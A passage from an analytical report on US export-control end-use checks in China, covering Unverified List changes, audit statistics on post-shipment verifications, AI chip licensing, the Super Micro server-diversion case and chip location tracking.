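BIS was still clearing Chinese parties in 2024, so some checks must have continued. It removed four from the Unverified List in December 2023 because it had verified them, according to BIS's *Removals From the Unverified List* (2023). It removed six more in July 2024 for the same reason, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 13 Entities Added to Unverified List*. The sources for the later changes are Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) for October 2024 and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Adds and Removes Persons from the Unverified List* (2025) for the revision of April 25, 2025 (90 FR 17339). The counts in the table include Hong Kong.

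| Rule in effect | Chinese parties added | Chinese parties removed |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | 31 | 9 |
| December 16, 2022 | None | 27, including YMTC |
| March 24, 2023 | 14 | None |
| August 22, 2023 | None | 27 |
| December 2023 | 13 | 4 |
| July 3, 2024 | 8 | 6 |
| October 16, 2024 | 3 | 1 |
| April 25, 2025 | 5 | 3 |

Removals fell sharply after August 2023, but this does not show that China became less cooperative. BIS had already cleared most of the parties it had listed because of scheduling problems, so fewer were left to remove. Nearly two thirds of the roughly 100 Chinese entries in April 2025 had Hong Kong addresses, many of them offices in commercial or industrial buildings. A trading firm that has left its office can stay on the list for years even if MOFCOM cooperates.

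The December 2023 additions are a better sign of trouble on the mainland. BIS's *Additions to the Unverified List* (2023) names the Xiamen company of Plexus, an American electronics manufacturer, and a plant in an industrial park owned by Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones. BIS gave no reason for either entry. An officer would almost certainly have found a plant in a Foxconn park, so a delayed visit is a more likely reason than a missing company, though the plant may have been unable to account for some goods. If delay was the reason, delays had returned 14 months after the 60-day policy began. By April 2025, BIS had removed both companies from the list, along with four others from the same group of 13.

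By April 2025 China was no longer the main source of new entries. BIS added six parties in Finland that month and five in China. There was no mass listing of Chinese factories like the one in October 2022, which suggests that either MOFCOM was arranging visits or BIS had become less willing to list companies when MOFCOM did not.

The April 2025 revision of the Unverified List is the latest confirmed one. The list of rules in BIS's annual report for fiscal 2025 includes no other revision between January 20 and September 30, 2025. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), which covers selected changes up to the end of June 2026, does not mention a later one. A small change in late 2025 or 2026 is still possible.

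Meanwhile, the threat behind the policy has weakened. Miller & Chevalier counted no additions to the Entity List in the first half of 2026. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the committee's departments had approved entries for more than 100 Chinese firms, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, but the Trump administration held them back to avoid friction with Beijing. MOFCOM could reasonably conclude that a company whose only fault was a blocked visit was in little danger of being listed.

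If MOFCOM let officers into Chinese factories out of fear of the Entity List, waits should have grown longer in 2026 as that fear faded. If visits continued at the same pace, MOFCOM must have had other reasons to allow them, such as keeping the trade truce intact or helping Chinese buyers get their licenses. BIS's annual report for fiscal 2025 gives a worldwide total of checks but no figure for China, and the total could have risen even if visits in China had stopped.

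## What do the published figures show?

BIS checks very few American exports to China. From fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2024, it approved 642 post-shipment verifications for mainland China and Hong Kong, while American companies recorded about 9.35 million exports there. That is about one verification for every 14,600 exports. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published these totals in its June 2026 audit. Nobody has published how many of the visits took place on the mainland or what share ended in a favorable rating.

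### The yearly totals

The auditors took the number of exports from raw customs data and the number of verifications from BIS's case management system.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications approved | Share of exports | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 0.0054% | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 0.0041% | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 0.0031% | 32,600 |
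| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 0.0125% | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 0.0097% | 10,300 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 0.0069% | 14,600 |

Even in fiscal 2023, the busiest year, officers checked only an eightieth of 1% of the items exported. The auditors wrote that officers check less than 1% each year, which is true but makes the checks sound far more common than they are.

Approvals almost quadrupled in fiscal 2023, the first year of the 60-day policy, and fell by 27% the year after. A supervisor in Washington approves a verification before anyone asks MOFCOM for a visit, so approvals measure what BIS wanted to check, not what China allowed. They may have fallen partly because BIS had worked through its backlog.

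BIS's system recorded 2,988 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal 2022 and 2023, according to the Office of Inspector General's May 2026 audit, and 676 of them mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. BIS approved 300 verifications for China and Hong Kong in the same two years, equal to about a tenth of the worldwide total. Some of these 300 were probably also among the Russia and Belarus checks, since goods suspected of going to Russia could pass through Hong Kong.

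From fiscal 2020 to 2022, BIS approved an average of 77 verifications a year for all industries in China and Hong Kong combined. That is about half the roughly 150 checks a year that the Commerce Department once promised, by GAO's count, for semiconductor licenses alone.

### Which exports should count?

In March 2026, Kessler objected to comparing the number of checks with total exports in his reply to the draft audit on Russia and Belarus. The June audit makes the same comparison for China. He wrote that the vast majority of American exports fall outside BIS's jurisdiction, and that many others, such as farm goods, carry too little risk to justify a visit.

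The EAR apply to nearly all commercial goods that leave the United States, including those that need no license. Some of these goods, such as soybeans, pose too little risk to need a check by an Export Control Officer, but including them in total exports makes the share that BIS checks look smaller.

A fairer comparison would count only the exports that someone might want to divert, but BIS has not published that number. If 1% of exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024 were worth checking, that would be about 17,900 exports, and BIS approved one verification for every 103 of them. That rate is still low, but it is 100 times the rate in the table.

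Counting exports also treats a box of valves the same as a rack of servers, and it ignores what an officer can learn about a company from a single visit. A factory may receive thousands of American shipments, and an officer who finds the machine in question and accurate records there has some reason to trust the factory with the rest. The share of Chinese buyers that BIS has visited must therefore be higher than the share of shipments it has checked, but no public figure shows how much higher.

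The yearly rates are also approximate because a verification and the shipment it concerns can fall in different fiscal years. A verification that BIS approved in October 2022, for example, may concern goods shipped the previous summer, in the fiscal year before. This matters less for the five-year total.

### Ninety-nine open files

The auditors found that 99 of the 642 verifications had stayed open in BIS's system for months or years. Officers had never conducted 23 of the 99. The goods in those 23 cases were worth $1,750,091, an average of about $76,000 per verification. Two verifications accounted for $664,000, and seven others for $117,075. The goods fell into ten categories, but the auditors left the category names out of the public version because BIS asked them to remove sensitive details.

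BIS's management learned of the missed visits from the auditors. It then flagged the Chinese companies internally for extra scrutiny before they received more American goods, even though, according to the auditors, BIS had neglected the visits.

Officers had conducted most of the other 76 verifications, but the specialists in Washington had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor within the five or ten days that BIS allows. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year: 30 for one to two years, four for two to three years, two for three to four years, and two for more than four.

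Many of these delays probably did little harm, since a favorable result needs no follow-up. They mattered in 13 cases with unfavorable or unverified results, where specialists had not put the Chinese parties on the internal watch list. Specialists had also failed to open an investigative lead in five cases. BIS corrected the 13 cases because of the audit.

BIS agreed to both of the auditors' recommendations. Supervisors are to track each verification from approval to closure and report to the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement on every approved verification and on the follow-up to bad results. If they do, BIS will always know how many of its approved checks in China have not yet been carried out.

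### BIS's objection

BIS rejected the auditors' main conclusion that its enforcement for China and Hong Kong had been inadequate. Kessler replied that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. The auditors agreed, but said that they had set out to examine the checks, and that these are BIS's main way of verifying that exported goods have not been diverted.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a good point about the wording. The auditors looked at how it manages verifications, not at its fines, seizures or prosecutions, which have grown. According to its annual report, BIS imposed about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in calendar 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. It also detained 705 shipments and seized 232 in fiscal 2025.

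The Office of Inspector General's figures on Russia and Belarus also suggest that most cases do not start with an end-use check. BIS opened 290 cases about exports to the two countries in the period under review, while 132 checks ended in a rating other than favorable. Even if all 132 checks had led to cases, more than half of the 290 cases would have started another way.

The largest fines are against American sellers. BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million in February 2026 for exporting chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. If a Chinese buyer has deceived its supplier, the supplier's records may show nothing wrong. A visit is one of the few ways to find out, so fines in the United States do not make up for the 23 visits that were not made in China and Hong Kong.

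The auditors also planned to assess how BIS selects verifications for items restricted from export to China, and will report separately if they find problems.

### Four measures that are easy to confuse

People discussing the checks often switch between four different measures. Only the coverage rate can be calculated for China with any confidence, and only for the mainland and Hong Kong together.

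| Measure | Calculation | China and Hong Kong, fiscal 2020 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage rate | Checks divided by shipments | About 0.007%, based on approved verifications |
| Completion rate | Checks carried out divided by checks approved | At most 96%, and probably lower |
| Share rated favorable | Favorable ratings divided by all ratings | Not published |
| Share of diversion detected | Diverted shipments found divided by all diverted shipments | Unknown |

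Officers never conducted 23 of the 642 verifications, so they completed at most 619. The true number is probably lower, because the auditors wrote only that "most" of the other 76 open verifications had taken place. If "most" means just over half, officers completed 582, or 91%.

Even 91% could be too high, because the 543 verifications BIS had closed may include some it rated unverified without a visit. Outsiders cannot count these without the ratings.

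Approval figures can be misleading. BIS approved 146 verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2021 and 2022, but BIS itself says China allowed no checks in either year.

BIS must have closed at least 115 of these 146 verifications by September 30, 2024, when the auditors' data end. Any verification from fiscal 2021 or 2022 that was still open on that date had been open for at least two years. Only eight of the 76 late files were that old. Even if all 23 unconducted verifications were equally old, at most 31 of the 146 were still open.

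Officers probably made some of these visits in Hong Kong and others on the mainland after MOFCOM resumed cooperation, and BIS probably closed some files as unverified because nobody could get in. BIS has not published the separate figures for Hong Kong and the mainland that would show the proportions.

The same problem affects the more than 130 checks that BIS claimed in testimony for the first year of the 60-day policy. It would be a mistake to divide them by the 238 verifications approved in fiscal 2023 to get a completion rate of about 55%, because the 130 may leave out Hong Kong and may include pre-license checks and visits that BIS had approved a year earlier.

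The share of diversion detected is the most important of the four measures and the hardest to find. To calculate it, BIS would need to know how many shipments were diverted without being detected. It could estimate this by checking a random sample of shipments, but its specialists choose the ones that look suspicious. The May audit concluded that BIS has "no real ability" to measure how much the checks improve compliance.

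### What could 174 perfect checks find?

A program can regularly catch offenders and still miss almost all of them. Suppose that buyers diverted 1% of the 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, or about 17,860 shipments. If BIS had picked its 174 verifications at random from all these exports, and officers had completed every one without error, they would have caught about two diverted shipments on average.

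Each check then has a 99% chance of landing on an honest shipment. The chance that all 174 do so is 0.99 multiplied by itself 174 times, or about 17%. The chance of finding at least one diverted shipment is therefore:

1 − 0.99^174 ≈ 0.83, or 83%

BIS would probably have a case to show Congress at the end of the year. On average, it would find 1.7 diverted shipments and miss about 17,860. Each diverted shipment has a 174 in 1,786,369 chance of being picked for a check, which is about 0.01%, or one in 10,300.

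The chance of finding something depends heavily on how common diversion is. The chance that a particular diverted shipment escapes does not.

| Share of shipments diverted | Diverted shipments | Chance of finding at least one | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89,318 | More than 99.9% | 8.7 |
| 1% | 17,864 | 83% | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 1,786 | 16% | 0.17 |
| 0.01% | 179 | 1.7% | 0.02 |

A year without a bad result would not prove much either. If 174 random, perfectly accurate checks found no diversion, BIS could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 1.7%. At that rate, 174 such checks would find nothing 5% of the time, yet more than 30,000 shipments would be diverted.

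Random checks on this scale would hardly deter a buyer in China. A company would have to divert about 7,100 shipments before there was a 50% chance that an officer would check at least one of them. The greater risk to the company is that a specialist will notice something odd about its orders.

### Targeting, notice and refusals

Real checks are neither random nor perfect, and good targeting makes them more effective than the calculation suggests. Suppose specialists can identify the riskiest tenth of exports, and that this tenth contains half of the diverted shipments. One in 20 shipments in that group would then be diverted, so 174 checks within it would find 8.7 diverted shipments on average, five times as many as before. Each diverted shipment in the group would have about a one in 1,030 chance of being checked. The other half of the diverted shipments would have no chance of being checked.

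How close BIS comes to this is unknown because its specialists keep no record of how they choose. Poor targeting could even do worse than chance, because if the specialists all learned to look for the same warning signs, a careful smuggler would only need to avoid them.

Advance notice reduces what officers can find on a visit. A company that has weeks to prepare may be able to borrow a machine back from the buyer, or produce papers that explain why it is missing. In the first example, if officers recognize a diverted shipment half the time, the chance of finding at least one in the year falls from 83% to 58%, and to 29% if they recognize one in five.

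The effect of refusals depends on which visits MOFCOM refuses. If it turned down a third of the 174 requests at random, 116 visits would remain, and the chance of finding at least one case would fall only to 69%. But if it refused exactly the visits where the company had something to hide, every completed check would be favorable.

A refusal can also help BIS, because a diverter can end up on the Unverified List without anyone proving that it diverted anything.

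A post-shipment verification, however thorough, comes too late to prevent the sale. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks that BIS completed worldwide in fiscal 2025 (2.9%) came before licensing, and BIS has not published how many of those were in China.

### Ratings from the Russia-related checks

The Office of Inspector General's May audit gives the results of all 676 checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. These results are the closest published substitute for China's missing ratings.

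| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 (82%) | 2 (1%) | 29 (17%) | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 (80%) | 36 (7%) | 65 (13%) | 502 |
| Both years | 544 (80%) | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) | 676 |

Kessler is correct that almost 20% of these checks had a result other than favorable, but most of those were checks that officers could not complete. Officers found signs of noncompliance in 38 checks, or just under 6%. The auditors did not make this distinction when they summarized his letter, writing that nearly 20% had ended in "unfavorable outcomes".

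The share of checks rated favorable also depends on whether uncompleted checks are counted. It is 80% of all 676 checks, but 93% of the 582 that officers were able to complete. If a government blocked more visits, the first figure could fall while the second stayed the same or rose.

The unfavorable share grew from 1% to 7% in a year. The specialists may have become better at choosing whom to check, or more buyers may have started sending goods to Russia after the United States tightened its controls in February 2022, five months into the fiscal year. The ratings fit both explanations equally well. An unfavorable rating also does not prove a violation. Investigators generally need four or five years to close a case, and BIS had closed only seven of the 290 cases on Russia and Belarus that it opened in the period.

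These percentages are not reliable estimates for China. In most of the Russia-related checks, officers looked for goods passing through third countries, many of which presumably admitted the officers readily. MOFCOM can block visits in mainland China, so the unverified share could easily be higher there. The unfavorable share could be higher because the temptation to divert advanced technology is strong, or lower because companies have time to prepare.

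The auditors had the records of all 642 verifications for China and Hong Kong, but they did not publish the ratings in their June audit. The only indication of the ratings is the 13 late files with bad results, which make up 17% of the 76 late files. Other late files may also have had bad results that specialists followed up properly. The late files are too unusual to support an estimate for the rest.

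### Who may see the results?

BIS has long treated check results in China as sensitive. In 2008, the Commerce Department barred GAO from publishing the number of checks there, even though that number had already appeared in public sources. The department worried that disclosing the number, or the kinds of goods BIS checked most often, could help violators.

The argument makes sense for figures on types of goods, because a smuggler who learned that BIS never checks a certain type of laboratory equipment could order that equipment. It is weaker for national totals, because companies can't use them to predict whether they will receive a visit. BIS seems to have come to accept this view, at least in part. It reviewed the June 2026 audit before publication, and the published version kept the yearly totals for China and Hong Kong but omitted the ten categories of goods.

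Totals by rating would reveal little more to a smuggler. But BIS may have a diplomatic reason to withhold them, because separate figures for the mainland would show how often MOFCOM had failed to arrange a visit, and BIS depends on MOFCOM to arrange future visits.

BIS has published totals for license applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List, but it has released nothing comparable for end-use checks. It published the license totals in July 2024 at the request of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS had reviewed 3,934 applications from 2018 to 2023 and approved 2,641 of them, worth about $335 billion.

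The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act*, which President Trump signed on August 19, 2025, requires annual reports to Congress on certain license applications and end-use checks. If Congress provides the money, the Secretary of Commerce must send the reports to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. They must give the date, location and result of each check.

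The law covers only companies on the Entity List or the Military End-User List in countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. It does not cover a company that is only on the Unverified List, although a failed check put it there. ArentFox Schiff notes in *Bill Requiring Commerce to Report Export License Application Information to Congress Proceeds* that the law also leaves out subsidiaries that the two lists do not name.

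The reports may therefore contain few recent checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security granted only 16 new licenses to Entity List companies in the last three quarters of 2025, according to its annual report, so officers should have few new licensed shipments to such companies to inspect. Most of the ordinary factories and traders that officers visit in China are probably on neither list.

The law exempts everything in these reports from public disclosure except aggregate statistics on license applications, so BIS does not have to publish even the number of checks. BIS must also leave out of the reports anything that could jeopardize an ongoing investigation. Since an unfavorable rating is supposed to produce an investigative lead, the worst results are the most likely to be missing from the reports the committees receive.

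The law now requires BIS to send Congress the information without being asked. The chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee could already request it, according to Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025). A full committee can still make confidential details public if it decides that withholding them is contrary to the national interest.

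The first report was due by August 19, 2026. None had become public by early December, and it is not publicly known whether BIS delivered one.

Congress can publish such records. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released information on applications by Nvidia and AMD to sell AI chips to China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that the companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The committee called the release the most detailed disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act. Its announcement describes the buyers and the approvals but does not mention end-use checks.

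## Can a visit establish who is using an AI chip?

A visit can establish that an AI server is in a certain room on a certain day, but usually not who is using it. The chips are small and valuable, and someone in another country can rent them over the internet. Where BIS should look depends on how the chips reached their user. If BIS licensed a sale to China, it knows the buyer but needs MOFCOM's consent to visit. If smugglers took the chips to China, the search has to start with the first buyer in the export records, which is often a company in a country such as Malaysia.

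### What an officer can see in a data room

Suppose an officer visits the invented logistics company in Penang and finds all 40 servers, switched on and with the right serial numbers. AI servers commonly hold eight chips each, so the company should have 320 chips. If its import papers, electricity bills and customer contracts also match what is in the room, the officer has good evidence that the servers arrived and that the company can run them.

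The chips are harder to confirm than the servers. The serial number on the case identifies the server, but the case looks much the same with or without chips inside. The officer can ask the operator to open a few machines or to have the machines list their chips. Either check takes time and some technical skill.

A favorable result can also become outdated soon after the officer leaves. A small crew with a truck could move 40 servers in a day. A second visit would reveal the move only if the company could not return the servers before the officer arrived.

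An officer can't detect remote use by inspecting the server room. The Penang company might rent all 320 chips to an AI developer in Shanghai while every server stays where the license requires. The rental contracts might name the developer, or they might name a reseller in Singapore that the officer has never heard of. Ownership is hard to establish for similar reasons. The officer can read the company's registration and interview its manager, but a listed shareholder may be acting for somebody else.

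An officer also can't tell what the chips are computing by looking at them, since the servers run hot and loud whether they are training a language model or simulating the weather. The operator may have records of each job, but a company that rents out computing power often doesn't know what its customers run and may have promised them not to look.

### Why chipmaking machines are easier to follow

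A visit is more useful when the item is a chipmaking machine. Lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, can be as big as a bus. A factory prepares a clean room for each one, and moving it takes weeks of dismantling and recalibration, so a machine that an officer finds at a factory is very likely to be there three months later.

These machines also need regular servicing, so the supplier's engineers keep coming back, and the factory wants them to. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would use this dependence. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. Negotiators had softened an earlier version that banned such servicing outright. A supplier of AI servers has much less leverage, because the buyer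 can run them for years without a visit from the manufacturer.

An engineer who confirms that a chipmaking machine is where it should be doesn't learn who buys the chips it makes. As with AI servers, it is easier to establish where the equipment is than how it is being used.

### Chips sold to China under license

As of December 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still reviews applications to sell certain AI chips to China case by case. These chips include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) introduced this policy on January 15, replacing a presumption of denial. It applies to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. More powerful chips, including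 Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, still face the presumption of denial.

An exporter that wants case-by-case review has to meet several conditions:

- The sale must not delay orders from American customers, and total shipments of the chip to China and Macau must not exceed half of those to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, or a sample that it chooses, in the United States.
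- The buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.
- The application must list the remote users located in China, Russia and six other places, or with a parent company there.

The policy requires outside testing and customer checks, but BIS's explanation of it does not mention visits. The laboratory confirms that the chips match the exporter's description, but its tests give no information about the buyer. The Chinese buyer is mostly responsible for screening remote users, and it has a commercial interest in renting out its capacity. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", which could include an end-use check. It could also require a visit in an individual license, but licenses are not public.

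BIS may not have looked closely at the buyers beforehand. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressured staff to speed up H200 approvals. A quick approval can still be careful, but pre-license checks in China are slow, and staff under pressure to approve sales quickly have little incentive to request one.

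Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reported that Kessler told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had gone to the mainland or Hong Kong. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August, after Beijing began to license imports case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each buyer had an allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, so this is consistent with the total of more than 879,000 chips that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November.

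On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips in the quarter ending October 25. The licensing policy remains in force, so Nvidia could resume sales and AMD can still apply for licenses.

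Officers could still check the chips already delivered. For a chip shipped to the mainland on the last day of that quarter, the reported 180-day limit on requests would expire on April 23, 2027. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each, so a few visits could cover much of what had arrived, a far larger share than BIS checks for exports in general.

Many more chips may be in Hong Kong. According to the same Reuters report, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, waiting for Beijing to let them in. If Nvidia's $2.4 billion covered all of them, each would have sold for only $4,000, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high. If the chips are there, the BIS officer in Hong Kong has a rare opportunity to count them before they enter the mainland, while they are still in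 storage and nobody can be using them remotely.

### When the first buyer is outside China

When chips are smuggled into China, the export filing lists a company in a transit country, and no one in China has asked MOFCOM for an End-User Statement. BIS therefore has no mainland address to visit and no Chinese document to refer to, so it has to begin with the company that took delivery. An officer in Malaysia or Singapore does not need MOFCOM's consent and can ask about shipments up to five years old.

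Until November 2026, exporters generally needed no license to send advanced chips to an independent company in Malaysia or Singapore, so no application prompted a pre-license check and BIS had little chance to stop a bad sale in advance. BIS's new rule on remote access changed that for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The rule also restores earlier license requirements for three groups of countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One group includes the United Arab Emirates, where BIS has an officer in Dubai.

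BIS can now send someone to check a buyer in Kuala Lumpur before the servers leave the factory. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sales, so BIS will normally see those servers only after delivery, if at all.

Visits in transit countries do less to deter shell companies than real data center operators, which have a lot to lose from a listing. A shell company set up for one large order has very little to lose, and its owners can register another under a new name. An officer who finds an empty warehouse knows the servers have gone, but BIS would again need MOFCOM's cooperation to follow them into China.

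The November rule therefore also puts pressure on governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and threatened them with import restrictions, tighter licensing and other measures. Malaysia or Singapore would have more reason to help an American officer find a missing shipment if its own access to chips depended on helping.

### The Super Micro case

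Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that a buyer outside China existed, at least in part, to pass servers on. The indictment, filed in New York on March 17, 2026, and unsealed two days later, named Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) gives the case number and dates. Super Micro is not a defendant and said it had cooperated with investigators, as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters on the day of the announcement.

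According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang had executives at a company in Southeast Asia order servers from Super Micro. The servers went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to the company, and from there to China. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million worth went to China in three weeks in the spring of 2025. Many reports mistake the $2.5 billion in purchases for the value of what was smuggled.

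The smaller figure is more useful for judging what inspections could do. It works out to about $24 million worth of servers a day. An officer who visited at the start of those three weeks and found everything in order could have filed an accurate report that was badly out of date by the end.

Inspections took place, or at least the defendants expected them. Prosecutors say the defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses while the real servers were on their way to China. Accounts differ on whom the replicas were meant to deceive. Shopifreaks' *DOJ charges three Supermicro employees, including co-founder, over $2.5B AI chip smuggling* (2026), a newsletter item, refers to compliance teams, most likely meaning Super Micro's own staff or auditors. Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) refers to customs inspectors and adds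 that the replicas were given the identities of real machines. Neither account establishes that a BIS officer visited the warehouses, so the case should not be cited as a failed end-use check.

The alleged deception is still a warning about end-use checks, because it targeted the simplest things an officer does. Someone who only counted the cases and compared the serial numbers could have been fooled. An inspector who picked a few machines at random and asked to see them run would have been much more likely to notice. The inspector would also have needed to be independent of the seller, since one of the accused sat on Super Micro's board.

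Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a fixer, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Patel reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defense. Sun's plea does not prove the charges against Liaw, but Sun could be an important witness.

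### Checking without a visit

Regulators and companies have three main alternatives to visits. Each answers a somewhat different question.

| Method | What it can verify | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Visit by an officer | That the servers are in the room that day, and what the company's records contain | Later moves, remote users, hidden owners |
| Location check on the chip | Roughly where the chip is, as often as the check runs | Who uses or owns it, and any chip that stops answering |
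| Exporter's check of its customer | The buyer's identity, business and declared owners | Hidden customers, and insiders at the seller who help them |
| Reporting by the data center | Who rents the chips, and how many | Renters behind a false name, and anything the operator conceals |

A trusted computer can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometers away. A slow network can make the chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. Repeating the check from several computers in known places can narrow the area further.

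Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to show that a server has left Penang for China, or even for Johor at the other end of Malaysia. It is not enough to identify a building, and it could confuse Johor with Singapore, just across a narrow strait. But it is usually enough to tell whether a chip is in China, the question Washington cares about most.

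Nvidia already has a tool of this kind. On November 30, 2026, it announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Neoclouds are companies that buy AI chips in bulk and rent them out. The software combines server data with signal delays to judge whether the chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). So far it covers more than 100,000 chips, far fewer than the 879,000 that BIS approved for China alone.

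凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that Nvidia has given no starting date for the requirement and has not explained whether it covers servers already in use. The software is not a satellite tracker and cannot switch a chip off. Servers send no reports if the buyer never installs the software or disconnects them. Missing reports are a useful warning, but as with an unverified check, somebody then has to find out whether the cause is smuggling or a broken connection. Nvidia plans to keep visiting customers after delivery to confirm that the chips are still in the approved place.

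The main American objection to compulsory location checks has come from the chip industry. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called such mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." China objects on security grounds. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed tracking chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Chinese buyers who distrust the chip have another reason to choose domestic ones, as Beijing wants them to.

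### Customer lists and rented computing power

Location checks do not help with remote use, because the chips stay where they are. BIS instead relies on what companies know about one another. The November rule requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays reporting by The Information that Nvidia has gone further, asking neoclouds who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips.

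Nvidia can make this demand because buyers are competing for its chips, which gives it more influence over a neocloud than an Export Control Officer has. But the accuracy of a customer list depends on what the neocloud knows about its customers. In the Super Micro case, the problem was allegedly inside the seller, so a better customer questionnaire would have made no difference.

A separate part of the November rule requires a license to supply a data center that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. That threshold equals about 570 chips at the 21,000 limit for case-by-case sales to China. If the Penang company's 320 chips were of the same class, they would total at most 6.7 million. The company could then rent all of them to the developer in Shanghai without crossing the threshold,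 unless its own license forbade this.

If the Penang room is linked to another of the same size, the two could reach 13.4 million units and exceed the threshold, because the rule adds together data centers that share work over a network. An officer who inspected only one room would not know about the link. The operator's rental records would show it, if they were accurate.

Existing data centers above the threshold that want to keep their Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens on the possibility that Chinese developers trained models on banned Blackwell chips in data centers abroad. The article adds that such centers will now have to certify that they serve no Chinese customers. That overstates the rule, which allows rentals below the threshold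 and lets BIS license larger ones.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could use rented chips to recommend videos or to train a language model. The exemption depends on what the chips are computing, and neither a visit nor a location check can establish that. Even the operator may know only what the customer tells it.

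Industry will probably contest parts of the rule. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds linked sites together. It also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of past rentals to Chinese companies "contestable." BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, but the rule is already in force.

### The Chip Security Act

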